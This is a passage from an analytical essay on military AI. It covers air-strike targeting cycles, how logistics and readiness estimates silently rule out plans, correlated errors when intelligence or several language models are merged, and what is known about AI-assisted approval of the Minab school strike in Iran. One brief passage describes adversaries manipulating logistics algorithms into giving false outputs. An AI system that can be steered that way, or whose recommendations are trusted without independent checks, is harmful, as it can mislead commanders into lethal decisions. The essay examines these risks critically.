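Armed forces may not know how much harm those mistakes do. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military can't know whether AI is helping or hurting unless it studies the results of the operations that use it. A headquarters that doesn't study those results will tend to act as if $c$ were close to zero.

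The argument also assumes that review is what slows a side down. If an aircraft needs three hours to reach its target, cutting the review from 30 minutes to five shortens the whole process by about 12%. If reviewers can work while the aircraft is in flight, the shorter review saves no time. In Iran, the supply of targets and review time weren't the only limits on the pace. CSIS attributes the slower pace after the tenth day partly to aircraft that needed maintenance and crews that needed rest.

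Finally, the argument assumes that striking faster wins wars. Cooper says US forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days. In July he reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The Iran war is a poor example of speed making an adversary obsolete, though it doesn't prove that a slower campaign would have done better. Karp's claim is more convincing for a battle between equally capable air forces, where the slower side may be hit before it can fire.

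### Can faster staff work buy time to think?

Faster software could save time without shortening review. Much of a staff's time goes into assembling information and writing documents, and if software did that work, people could spend longer on judgment. The US military's process for planning air strikes is a good test of this because Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco have analyzed it stage by stage. The process takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of the day's flying.

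| Stage | Hours before flying starts | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Set objectives and guidance | 72–60 | Not examined |
| Develop and rank targets | 60–36 | Replace separate spreadsheets and slides with one up-to-date database |
| Choose weapons, then assign and schedule aircraft | 48–18 | Gather data for the people choosing weapons; draft the schedule in minutes |
| Write and send the orders | 18–12 | Produce them almost at the push of a button |

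The three-day length of the targeting cycle dates from the Vietnam War. It repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because he had to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had suddenly become priorities. Dynamic strikes avoid the wait, but the military traditionally keeps only a few aircraft ready for them. In Iran, nearly a third of the targets were dynamic, so much of the campaign already ran at least partly outside the three-day cycle.

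Better software could make the process safer as well as faster. Headquarters often work from different copies of the target list, and someone using an old copy may attack a place that has since been moved to the no-strike list. The ranked list locks 36 hours before flying starts, because one late change affects aircraft, tankers and timings throughout the plan. Software that quickly works out those effects would make it easier to add a target, and should also make it easier to drop one when new information raises doubts.

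Scheduling now takes 12 to 18 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect that software could cut this to a few hours, including human review. If that saved ten hours, and ten reviewers each spent those hours on a list of 400 targets, each target would get another 15 minutes of review. In discussing ammunition resupply, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that a staff can use the time saved either to respond faster or to review plans for longer and explore more alternatives. Planning tools like those in the Air Force's DASH experiments, which produced plans in under a minute, give staffs the same choice.

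The benefit can disappear quickly if the workload grows. Cukor estimated that analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data before Maven, which left 3 hours in every 100 for analysis. If software halved the gathering time and the number of targets stayed the same, analysts would have 51.5 hours for analysis, about 17 times as much. If the number of targets then doubled, gathering would take 97 hours again, and the remaining 3 hours would have to cover twice as many targets. Each target would get half as much analysis as before the software arrived.

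Israel's experience suggests that militaries can easily use the time they save to carry out more strikes. Airwars cites a report by the magazine +972 that, before October 2023, the Israeli air force would have run out of targets of military value if it had attacked 100 to 200 a day. The October 7 attacks would have led to heavy bombing in any case, but the Gospel, Israeli software that suggests targets, removed the shortage that would have slowed it. Israel struck an average of about 478 targets a day in the first weeks of the war in Gaza.

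Strike counts for Iran are public but review times aren't, so nobody outside the military can say how much of the saved time went to judgment. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders who see software move information quickly may underestimate how many people and how much time judgment still needs. They also expect the software to reduce the number of people in the air-planning process. If a headquarters reassigns half its reviewers, review has to take twice as long for each target to get the same attention.

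A commander could protect review time by setting a minimum for each target and letting that limit the number of strikes. With ten reviewers on duty around the clock and a minimum of 30 minutes per target, the limit would be 480 targets a day. US forces mostly stayed below that after the tenth day, so the rule would have constrained them mainly on the busiest days. On the first of those days, most of the targets came from a list that reviewers could have checked months earlier.

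## How can supply and readiness estimates remove options unseen?

Maintenance and crew rest helped to slow the air campaign against Iran. In planning, limits like these usually take effect before a commander sees any plans. A plan fails the staff's feasibility test when somebody's estimate of supplies, transport or readiness shows that the force couldn't carry it out. The test normally saves the commander from having to consider impossible plans. But it also gives whoever makes the estimate some control over which plans the commander sees, and once a plan has been dropped, nobody has much reason to recheck the estimate.

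Suppose a force has 900 tonnes of ammunition and uses 90 tonnes a day. That is enough for 10 days of fighting, so a nine-day attack is feasible. If the staff estimates daily use at 120 tonnes, the ammunition appears to last only 7.5 days and the attack no longer looks feasible. Any estimate above 100 tonnes a day has this effect, so an officer who enters 120 instead of 90 rules out the attack, perhaps without knowing that anyone was considering it.

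### Margins and priorities

The higher figure doesn't have to be a mistake. If the real expectation is 90 tonnes, and the brigade, the division and the corps each add 10% to be safe, the result is almost exactly 120:

$$\text{days of supply}=\frac{900}{90\times 1.1^3}\approx 7.5$$

Each margin is reasonable, but together they add a third to the estimate, and the officers at corps may not know that two other headquarters have already added theirs.

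An optimizer (software that searches for the best plan within set limits) can apply a margin as a required probability. Suppose average daily use over the nine days follows a bell curve centered on 90 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 10. The attack then has an 84% chance of staying within 100 tonnes a day. If the designers require 95%, the software has to allow for about 106 tonnes a day, so it excludes the attack. Some commanders would accept a 16% chance of running short, for example if waiting were more dangerous.

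Ranked priorities can also remove a plan unseen. Some optimizers look for the plans that do best on the top priority and use the next one only to break ties. If the top priority is a low risk of running out of ammunition and the next is low casualties, a plan with a 2% risk and 60 expected casualties beats one with a 3% risk and 20 expected casualties. The optimizer would return the first plan however many more casualties it was expected to cause. If the optimizer used weights, as the formulas that rank generated plans do, the 40 additional casualties could outweigh one percentage point of supply risk.

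### Germany in August 1914

The best-known case of a logistics estimate overriding a head of state's order predates computers. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, had adopted his predecessor's idea of defeating France quickly to avoid a long two-front war, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. On August 1, 1914, German officials misinterpreted vague words from the British foreign secretary, and Kaiser Wilhelm II concluded that Germany could fight only Russia. He told Moltke to march the whole army east.

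According to HistoryNet, Moltke replied, "Your Majesty, it cannot be done. The deployment of millions cannot be improvised." He said the Kaiser would get a disorganized mob with no supply arrangements, because those had taken a year to complete. A 2018 retelling on the blog Chicago Boyz mentions 11,000 trains scheduled to pass at ten-minute intervals. The Kaiser said, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer," referring to the elder Moltke, who had beaten France in 1870–71. *Military decision-making in Wilhelmine Germany* describes the Kaiser's power over military decisions as extensive and almost unchecked, but he had no timetable of his own to counter Moltke's. Britain's real position became clear that night, and the army went west.

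Historians still disagree about whether the railways could have done it. Hermann von Staabs, a railway general, learned of the exchange only after the war. Barbara Tuchman reports in *The Guns of August* that he took it as a slur on his department and wrote a book to refute it. His charts showed four of the seven western armies reaching the east by August 15, leaving three to hold off France. But Staabs was defending his department's reputation, and he had years of peacetime to work out his schedule. Moltke had to answer on the spot, and Germany had no current plan for a main deployment in the east because the General Staff had scrapped it in April 1913.

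Both men could have been right, because they were answering different questions. The Kaiser asked for the whole army at once, while Staabs described moving just over half of it in two weeks. By his own account, Moltke told the Kaiser that strong forces could go east once the western deployment was complete. So the limit could be relaxed given more time, and the argument should have been about how much time. The staff may have made the most important decision in 1913, when it stopped updating the eastern plan and so removed an option 16 months before the Kaiser asked for it.

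### How units report readiness

Planners also need to know which units can fight. Herrera (2020), in *The Fundamentals of Military Readiness*, a guide for the US Congress, explains how American units rate themselves. A unit gets a score from 1 (best) to 4 in each of four areas: personnel, equipment on hand, equipment in working order, and training. The worst of the four becomes its overall "C-level", although the commander can raise or lower it. (The Vietnam hamlet survey averaged its grades, which hid the bad ones. This method can hide the good ones.)

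In Herrera's training example, a unit counts as trained in two of its five essential tasks, needs practice in two and is untrained in one. With 3 points for trained, 2 for needs practice and 1 for untrained, it scores 11 out of 15, or 73%. That would normally earn a training rating of 2, but the untrained task lowers it to 3. Even if everything else about the unit is perfect, it reports C-3 overall. If the untrained task is crossing rivers and the plan involves no rivers, software that considers only C-1 and C-2 units would leave out a unit that was ready for the job. Units also rate each task "yes", "qualified yes" or "no", and those ratings would be a much better basis for choosing units for a particular plan.

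Auditors questioned the reliability of US readiness reports for more than a decade up to 1998, according to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2003). They have kept finding errors since. In 2018, nine of ten Marine squadron commanders in a sample had misreported their aircraft readiness, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Marine Aviation Commanders Failing To Report Accurate Readiness Rates*. Five of them overstated how many aircraft could perform their missions, Marine Corps Times (2018) reports. The overstatements were small, often one or two aircraft, and the DoD Inspector General's *United States Marine Corps Aviation Squadron Aircraft Readiness Reporting* (2018) attributes them to unclear guidance that commanders interpreted differently. Better software wouldn't fix that, because it would add up numbers that meant different things.

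The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Surge Sealift Readiness Reporting* (2020) shows how reporting errors can get into war plans. The United States keeps 50 cargo ships to carry its forces' equipment at the start of a war. Each is listed as available, available with limitations, or not available. Officials add up the deck space of every ship in the first two groups, and planners use the total to schedule deliveries. Inspectors had found 32 serious defects on the 15 ships that the military owns. By the auditors' reading of the rules, each defect required a report that the ship could not perform a primary mission, but in 28 cases the contractors running the ships didn't file one. US Transportation Command, which moves American forces and supplies around the world, objected that a "major" defect doesn't always keep a ship in port. It said a technical authority had cleared one of the disputed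 ships but never gave the auditors the document.

A total can be nearly right and still mislead. One ship, the *Mendonca*, has about 388,000 of the fleet's 10.7 million square feet of cargo space, or less than 4%. It can carry the equipment of an armored brigade, which has 1,327 vehicles, including 87 tanks. If the *Mendonca* can't sail, the total is still more than 96% correct, but a commander may be expecting a brigade whose tanks haven't been shipped.

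Most of these errors made forces look readier than they were, which lets unworkable plans through. But three of the 15 ships were available more often than the records showed, and errors in that direction rule out workable plans. These errors are harder to discover because nobody tries a plan that has been ruled out, whereas somebody investigates when a ship listed as available fails to sail.

Congress's auditors reported in April 2024 that the Navy's data on its ships' crews were unreliable. Maurer (2026), in *Military Readiness*, told the Senate that the Navy still had to act on their recommendations as of February 2026. Maurer also shows that a limiting factor can be small. According to program officials, only two available technicians are trained for one type of maintenance on the B-2 bomber.

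### Tools in use, in testing and on paper

Maintenance forecasting, which uses data from a machine to predict which parts will fail, has the longest history. The Pentagon issued its first policy on it in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO's *Military Readiness* found that the services were running pilot programs but did not regularly use the forecasts to decide when to replace parts. Luckenbaugh (2026), in *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges*, reports that the military has turned to AI while it struggles with shortages of parts and trained mechanics. A forecast can change which aircraft a planner thinks are usable. If a squadron has 12 aircraft and software flags four as likely to fail, the planner may never propose a plan that needs ten, even if all 12 would have flown.

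Some newer tools are already close to operations. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes technical experts building dozens of prototypes beside Transportation Command's staff during the Iran war. The Army was using AI for logistics in the Pacific by June 2026, according to *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics* (Hlad, 2026). *US Army fields new system for sweeping munitions planning, management* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in October the Army fielded a new munitions planning system, TACTMIS, to replace an older one. Such a system can filter plans with or without AI, because it needs only a stock figure and a rate of use.

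The Marines are still testing their "logistics decision engine", which is meant for a whole theater of war (Hlad 2026, *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?*). Charles River Analytics, a software company, says it is developing a prototype that estimates ammunition stocks where reports are scarce. That could be very useful to a planner who would otherwise have no figure. But a figure such as "900 tonnes" looks the same on a screen whether somebody counted it or a model inferred it.

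*New data model predicts how deployments affect future readiness* (Myers, 2022) describes a model that estimates how a deployment today will affect readiness three years later. If planning software treated such a forecast as a limit, it could rule out sending a ship now because the ship would be less available in three years. That might be wise, but it is a choice between present and future risks, and a senior commander should make it.

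In June 2026 a defense official said the aim was to help commanders decide whether they are "logistically supported to initiate their next effort", DefenseScoop (2026) reports. If the software only answers no, the commander can't tell whether the force is 10 tonnes short or 1,000. An enemy might also try to make the software give that answer. General Randall Reed, who leads Transportation Command, has warned that adversaries could manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence" (DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026)). An enemy who made a usable port look closed would remove every plan that depends on it without having to attack.

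### Ammunition resupply and the missing spreadsheets

The most detailed public proposal is Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's plan for supplying Army artillery. Maven lets guns and rocket launchers fire faster, so they run out of ammunition sooner. Maven already holds the planned targets, from which staffs could forecast demand. The proposal would add the firing units' stocks and their expected needs for up to 72 hours, the depots' stocks, the available trucks, and a live map of usable roads. Software like that of the parcel companies would then plan the deliveries in minutes, though those companies don't have to deliver under shelling. Some parts, including a digital stock report and the road-mapping tools, are in development, but the whole system doesn't exist.

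The main obstacle is still that data is kept in individual units' spreadsheets. A Pentagon review identified the general problem 20 years ago, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see relatively little progress since then with information about stocks, trucks and drivers. Units have some good reasons to withhold data, such as the fear that outsiders will misunderstand it. Collins, an Army lieutenant, argues that much of the supply data the Army does collect goes unused. The U.S. Army's *From Reactive to Proactive* reports that logisticians at the XVIII Airborne Corps found even current stock figures weren't enough to forecast needs, because they also had to know what the guns had already fired.

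Someone therefore has to decide how the software treats missing data. Say eight of ten units report 90 tonnes each, and the other two, which last reported 90 tonnes each, haven't sent an update. If the software counts the missing reports as zero, it calculates a total of 720 tonnes, which lasts eight days at 90 tonnes a day, and rules out the nine-day attack. If it reuses the last reports, it keeps the attack as an option, even if both units have since fired everything they had. Missing data about people can also remove options. In one of Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's examples, a squadron has two suitable aircraft and two pilots, but the database doesn't record whether the pilots are qualified to use the missile. Software that treats "unknown" as "no" would drop the mission, even though a phone call might have confirmed that the pilots were qualified.

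### What a commander would need to see

To contest an estimate, a commander needs to know which limit ruled out the plan (the binding constraint), where the figure came from, and what it would cost to relax the limit. For the nine-day attack, a useful screen might show this:

| | Nine-day attack, ruled out |
|---|---|
| Binding constraint | Ammunition: the attack needs 1,080 tonnes and the force has 900 |
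| Source | Expected use of 90 tonnes a day, plus three margins of 10%; all ten units reported within the past 12 hours |
| Cost of relaxing it | 18 ten-tonne truckloads from the neighboring brigade by the end of day seven; or a cap of 100 tonnes a day; or no margins and a 16% chance of running short |

With this information, a commander could challenge the margins, ask for the trucks or agree that the attack is a bad idea. Software can recalculate a plan and fill in the last row in minutes, while an overworked supply officer might need hours.

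For many problems, optimizers can also calculate a shadow price, which is how much the best plan's score would improve if a limit were slightly looser. This works for ammunition, which can be added in small amounts, but not for bridges, because half a bridge is useless. To show what a second bridge would change, the software has to run the search again with that bridge included. In the river-crossing example, the shortage of bridging ruled out 12 of the 27 possible assignments, and one borrowed bridge would restore all 12.

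An optimizer rejects too many plans for anyone to read about them all, so a headquarters could display only those that fail on a single constraint by a small amount, such as 20%. The nine-day attack would qualify. Its 18 truckloads would have to come from the neighboring brigade, so the decision may belong to the division commander, who would never hear of the plan if the software had dropped it.

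## What is lost when one system merges all the intelligence?

A headquarters that merges its intelligence in one system gets a fuller picture, but it can lose the disagreements between sources that would have exposed a mistake. How much it loses depends on whether those sources make their mistakes independently.

Suppose three analysts each judge whether the enemy company is still opposite the brigade's northern crossing site. Each is wrong 10% of the time, and the commander goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them are wrong is

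$$3\times 0.1^2\times 0.9+0.1^3=0.028$$

or 2.8%. But if all three rely on the same drone feed, and it misleads them 10% of the time, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time. The second and third analysts add nothing.

The commander also loses the warning that comes from analysts disagreeing. When the majority of three independent analysts is wrong, one of them disagrees in 27 cases out of 28, and a commander who asks why may still find the mistake. If the same feed misleads all three, they agree on the wrong answer and the commander gets no such warning.

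### Counting one report twice

Suppose the company is equally likely to be there or gone, and then a drone report arrives that is four times as likely if the company is there as if it is gone. The probability that it is there rises to 80%. If the same report arrives again by another route and the software treats it as new, the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1 and the probability to 94%, even though the second copy adds no evidence.

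Two summaries of one video can cause this, but some overlaps are harder to spot. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that two streams of data may rely on the same map, or one may already include measurements from the other.

Overlap can also build up as systems exchange estimates. *State Estimation* (2026) describes "circular reasoning" between connected robots that send their estimates back and forth. Two headquarters could do the same. If each has an independent estimate of the company's position with a typical error of 1 kilometer, combining the two reduces the typical error to 0.71 kilometers. But if they keep exchanging their combined estimates and count every message as new evidence, the claimed error falls to 0.35 kilometers after four messages.

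Engineers can correct for an overlap they know about, or have systems exchange only what is new in each measurement. When they don't know how the errors are related, they can use a method called covariance intersection. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the variances (squared typical errors) of two estimates, the combined variance $P$ is

$$\frac{1}{P}=\frac{\omega}{P_A}+\frac{1-\omega}{P_B},\qquad 0\le\omega\le 1$$

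Covariance intersection combines estimates using weights that add up to one, so it can't count the same evidence twice. In an example from *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), two estimates each have a variance of 1. Ordinary fusion would halve the variance, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1.

Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2024), in *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation*, call such methods conservative because they guarantee that the system doesn't underestimate its error. However, the system gives up a real gain if the reports were in fact independent. The guarantee also requires that no incoming report understate its own error, so it doesn't protect against a decoy that fools both sensors.

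### Israel in 1973

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and surprised its army. The Agranat Commission (1974), the state inquiry that followed, found that the army's Intelligence Branch was the only body in the country that evaluated intelligence. The branch's assessment was the only one that reached the chief of staff, the defense minister, the prime minister and the cabinet.

The branch held firmly to what Israelis called "the conception", the view that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Many warning reports came in, but the branch explained the Egyptian buildup as an exercise and the Syrian one as defensive. On October 5 it still gave war a "low probability". At about 4:30 the next morning, its director reported that war would start at 6 p.m., but it started at about 2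 p.m.

The army had no good fallback when the Intelligence Branch's assessment failed, because the fallback also depended on the branch. The branch's director had promised enough warning to call up the reserves, but the commission found no grounds for that promise. The army had relied on it and made no detailed plan for its regular forces to hold off both enemies alone.

Some Israelis had seen the danger, but Israel had no second assessment with enough standing to compete with the prevailing one. Uri Bar-Joseph, a scholar of the 1973 failure, told Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, that many people in military intelligence gave warnings and that its director ignored them. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, adds that Zvi Zamir, head of the foreign intelligence agency Mossad, correctly warned the government.

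After the war, the military had its regional commands produce competing analyses. Mossad, the Foreign Ministry and the domestic security service Shin Bet set up their own analysis departments. Military intelligence also created a devil's advocate office to argue against its assessments and send papers directly to decision-makers.

In *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, Kuperwasser (2007), a former head of military intelligence's research division, notes that individual analysts could also write "different opinion" memos but didn't do so regularly. He suggests that the official assessment may already have included their views. Analysts may also have worried about their careers, although he says senior officers didn't criticize those who wrote the memos.

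The reforms changed less than this list suggests. JPPI's *Israel's Intelligence Agencies and Military Need More Civilian Oversight* argues that military intelligence kept its near-monopoly because it was by far the biggest agency and had the most satellites and other assets.

### October 7, 2023

The Israeli military's devil's advocate unit did its job in 2023, but it made no difference. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report that the head of the unit gave four warnings in the three weeks before Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza. Two were papers sent to all the senior decision-makers. The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, partly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving closer. The forecast was good, but the article doesn't mention any warning of a specific date or a mass invasion,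 so commanders may not have known how to respond.

A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, wrote in an email that Hamas had practiced the invasion plan that Israelis called "Jericho Wall". *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study published by the US research center IDA, quotes the email and concludes that senior officials ignored analysts' warnings.

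The army's own account is hard to reconcile with this. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that one of the army's main investigations found that nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". Israel National News reports that a later committee of military experts disagreed, concluding that the army had high-quality information that could have prompted an alert if analyzed professionally. Zitun also reports that the chief of staff, who had once led military intelligence, first heard of the "Jericho Wall" document two weeks after the war began.

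A former deputy foreign minister, writing in The Jerusalem Post, blames the design of the dissent unit. It answered to the intelligence chief whose assessments it criticized. It was also too small to go through the raw intelligence and relied mainly on summaries that other analysts had already filtered. It could disagree with those analysts but was likely to miss whatever they had left out. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a book about the unit, describes a growing gap between the unit's resources and the volume of material, along with increasing trust in "quantification and automation".

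The Israeli army's findings on the October 7 attack include overreliance on technological surveillance, according to the Center for Israel Education (2025). Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that Major General Roni Numa, who is investigating the handling of "Jericho Wall", was shocked to learn that some units thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic experts. If ten analysts read the same faulty transcript and nobody listens to the call, all ten will work from the same error.

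These accounts don't show that an AI system's merged picture caused the failure. They also come mostly from the army's own inquiries and from leaks. Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, reports that Israel was still waiting for a state commission three years after the attack.

### Warnings that nobody put together

The night before the attack is also the best argument for merging intelligence. *October 7* (Eyal and Ben Kimon, 2026) reports five warning signs: dozens of newly activated SIM cards, unusual movements by rocket units, changes in the deployment of anti-tank forces, suspicious activity by senior Hamas officials, and the Hamas military chief entering an underground shelter. Officials judged each sign separately and found an explanation for it.

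Suppose an attack is likely on one night in 1,000, and each of five signs is three times as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night. Any one sign raises the probability only to about 0.3%, which is easy to dismiss. If the signs are independent, all five together multiply the odds by $3^5=243$ and raise the probability to about 20%, which few commanders would ignore.

But a Hamas exercise could also have produced several of these signs at once. In that case they would be closer to one sign counted five times, and 20% would be far too high. Software can put the five reports on one screen, but someone still has to judge whether they share an innocent cause. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Shin Bet agents dismissed 45 SIM card activations because there had been a similar number at the same time the year before.

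Poor connections between Shin Bet and the army made things worse. Shin Bet sent intelligence over WhatsApp, and the army didn't properly pass it up the chain of command, Zitun reports. A remark can also go unnoticed inside a well-connected system, as an analyst's reportedly did before the strike on the school in Minab.

### Separate agencies with the same belief

Separate agencies can still make the same errors. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. Much of the case on biological weapons rested on one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. The Defense Intelligence Agency had passed on his false claims in almost 100 reports. Even without fusion software, the agencies had effectively counted one source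 many times.

State Department analysts disputed the claim about the nuclear program, and Energy Department specialists doubted that Iraq had bought certain aluminum tubes to enrich uranium. The joint estimate included these objections, but they didn't change its main conclusions.

Something similar happened in Israel in 2023. Roll points out that military intelligence and Shin Bet shared responsibility for assessing Gaza, whereas a single agency had assessed Egypt and Syria in 1973. Yet Israel's military, Shin Bet and political leaders all failed to consider a mass invasion, The Jerusalem Post reports. Bar-Joseph thinks there was more conformity in 2023 than in 1973, even though more agencies did analysis.

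### Is a second model an independent check?

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that competing employers can make worse hires overall if they all use the same ranking algorithm, even when it is more accurate than each employer's own judgment. Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a headquarters that consults a second company's model might not avoid monoculture.

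*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studied sets of 349, 71 and 20 models and found substantial agreement between models even when both were wrong. Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although there was no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models had more similar errors, so improving accuracy may not solve the problem of shared errors.

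*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select its answer. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

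These were multiple-choice questions, where many models can pick the same tempting wrong option. Models that write their own assessments can be wrong in more ways, so they may share errors less often.

A common way to express the problem is the effective number of votes. If $n$ models have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

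independent ones. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study of AI evaluation panels titled "Nine judges, two effective votes". By this formula, nine judges are worth two if $\rho$ is about 0.44. Adding more judges would hardly help, because even a thousand would be worth only about 2.3.

Consulting a second model is still worthwhile, mainly because it may disagree with the first. Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about the enemy and each gets ten wrong. If they share five of those errors, they disagree on ten questions, which an officer can investigate. They agree on the other 90, of which 85 (94%) are right. If their errors were independent, almost 99% of their shared answers would be right. A commander who treats agreement between the models as near-certainty would therefore be overconfident.

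If a second model is used to check the first and both work from the same faulty picture, both will probably be wrong. A headquarters would get a better check by giving the second model the original reports and withholding the first model's answer.

### Three ways to keep an independent view

The main remedies address different errors:

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
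| Preserve dissent beside the main assessment | A conclusion that some analysts already doubt | An error that everyone shares; a warning that leaders ignore |
| Trace every report to its original source | One source counted many times | Separate sources misread in the same way |
| Have a separate team work from raw data | Mistakes in filtering and interpretation | Faulty raw data; assumptions that both teams share |

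Preserving dissent takes little effort, but attempts to do it have a poor record. Leaders didn't act on the warnings from Israel's unit. In the United States, CIA director William Colby proposed a devil's advocate after the 1973 war, but *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* reports that nobody put the idea into effect. Dissent might have more influence if commanders had to answer it in writing, though they could easily turn that into a formality.

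Software seems best suited to tracing sources. A map could display "three reports, one drone" next to the enemy company's symbol, and a similar label would have been useful for Curveball's reports. Agencies often hide their sources' identities, even from allies, but they could attach a code showing that two reports come from the same person without naming that person.

Separate teams are the most independent option but also the most expensive, and they can still be wrong. In 1976 the CIA let a team of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess its evidence on Soviet forces. The team's conclusions were more alarming than the CIA's, and many later proved exaggerated. The book about Israel's dissent unit argues that even when the unit's own forecasts are wrong, it is valuable because it makes analysts compete over interpretations and expose their assumptions.

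A brigade can't duplicate its whole intelligence staff, but it could have two officers check the judgment the plan depends on most. Before the river crossing, they would get the drone video, the intercept and the prisoner's statement, but not the software's assessment, and decide whether the company is still there.

The brigade could also test whether such a check is independent by recording how often the officers disagree with the software. If the officers and the software are each wrong 10% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they should disagree about 18% of the time. If they disagree only 2% of the time, and later events show that both are wrong about 10% of the time, they are making nearly all the same mistakes.

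## What is known about AI and human approval in the Minab school strike?

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public record consists of leaks from officials, satellite images, witness accounts and a United Nations investigation. These sources point fairly consistently to an old record that still listed the school as part of a military base. They contain much less information about how Maven contributed or what the people who approved the target looked at.

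### From the database to the launch

The school building was once inside a compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images examined by Human Rights Watch (2026) show that a wall separating the school from the rest of the compound went up between February and September 2016. The school also got its own entrance, without a guard post. It had therefore been separate for more than nine years when the missiles hit. It was still fewer than 100 yards from a Guard naval installation, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*.

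At least one American analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times reported in June 2026 that others missed the analyst's note and that the military's intelligence systems weren't connected to each other. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a satellite image from December 1, 2025, three months before the strike, that shows people in front of the walled-off school.

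Officers at US Central Command created the target's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a preliminary finding of the military's inquiry that the New York Times reported and Futurism relayed. Defense One describes a process in which planners turn the target database into a war plan, and the operations staff uses that plan to write orders for units. A wrong label can therefore pass from the database into an order without anyone looking at the building again.

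In September, Bloomberg cited people involved in the internal review who said that military records still labeled the school as a Guard facility and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day (summarized in EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). They also said that some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much and that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Kalinin, 2026), an account of the Bloomberg report on the Ukrainian news site Focus, adds that the Pentagon had relied on old satellite images.

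A teacher in the schoolyard said the first missile hit at about 11:16 a.m. and the second less than a minute later, according to Airwars (2026). The school had announced it was closing because of the war, but many parents said they had half an hour or less to collect their children.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Central Command's Admiral Cooper testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The military opened a formal investigation in March (Michigan Public, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). It put off a related review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report relayed by the Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school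 strike*, 2026). By October, senior officials planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026).

### How many people died

Early counts were higher than later ones. In March, Michigan Public reported at least 165 deaths, Iranian state media reported 168, and both The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and Human Rights Watch reported at least 175. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said rescuers couldn't identify about 40% of the bodies at first, which may explain some of the confusion.

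On April 9, after DNA tests, Minab's prosecutor lowered the official death toll from 168 to 156, including 120 students and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars has since identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The UN investigation also reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. These later figures are probably the best available because they are based on individual names.

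### What the UN investigators concluded

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent experts, published its findings in September, concluding that the school building was the intended point of impact. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission ruled out a stray missile and accidental damage from an attack on the Guard compound.

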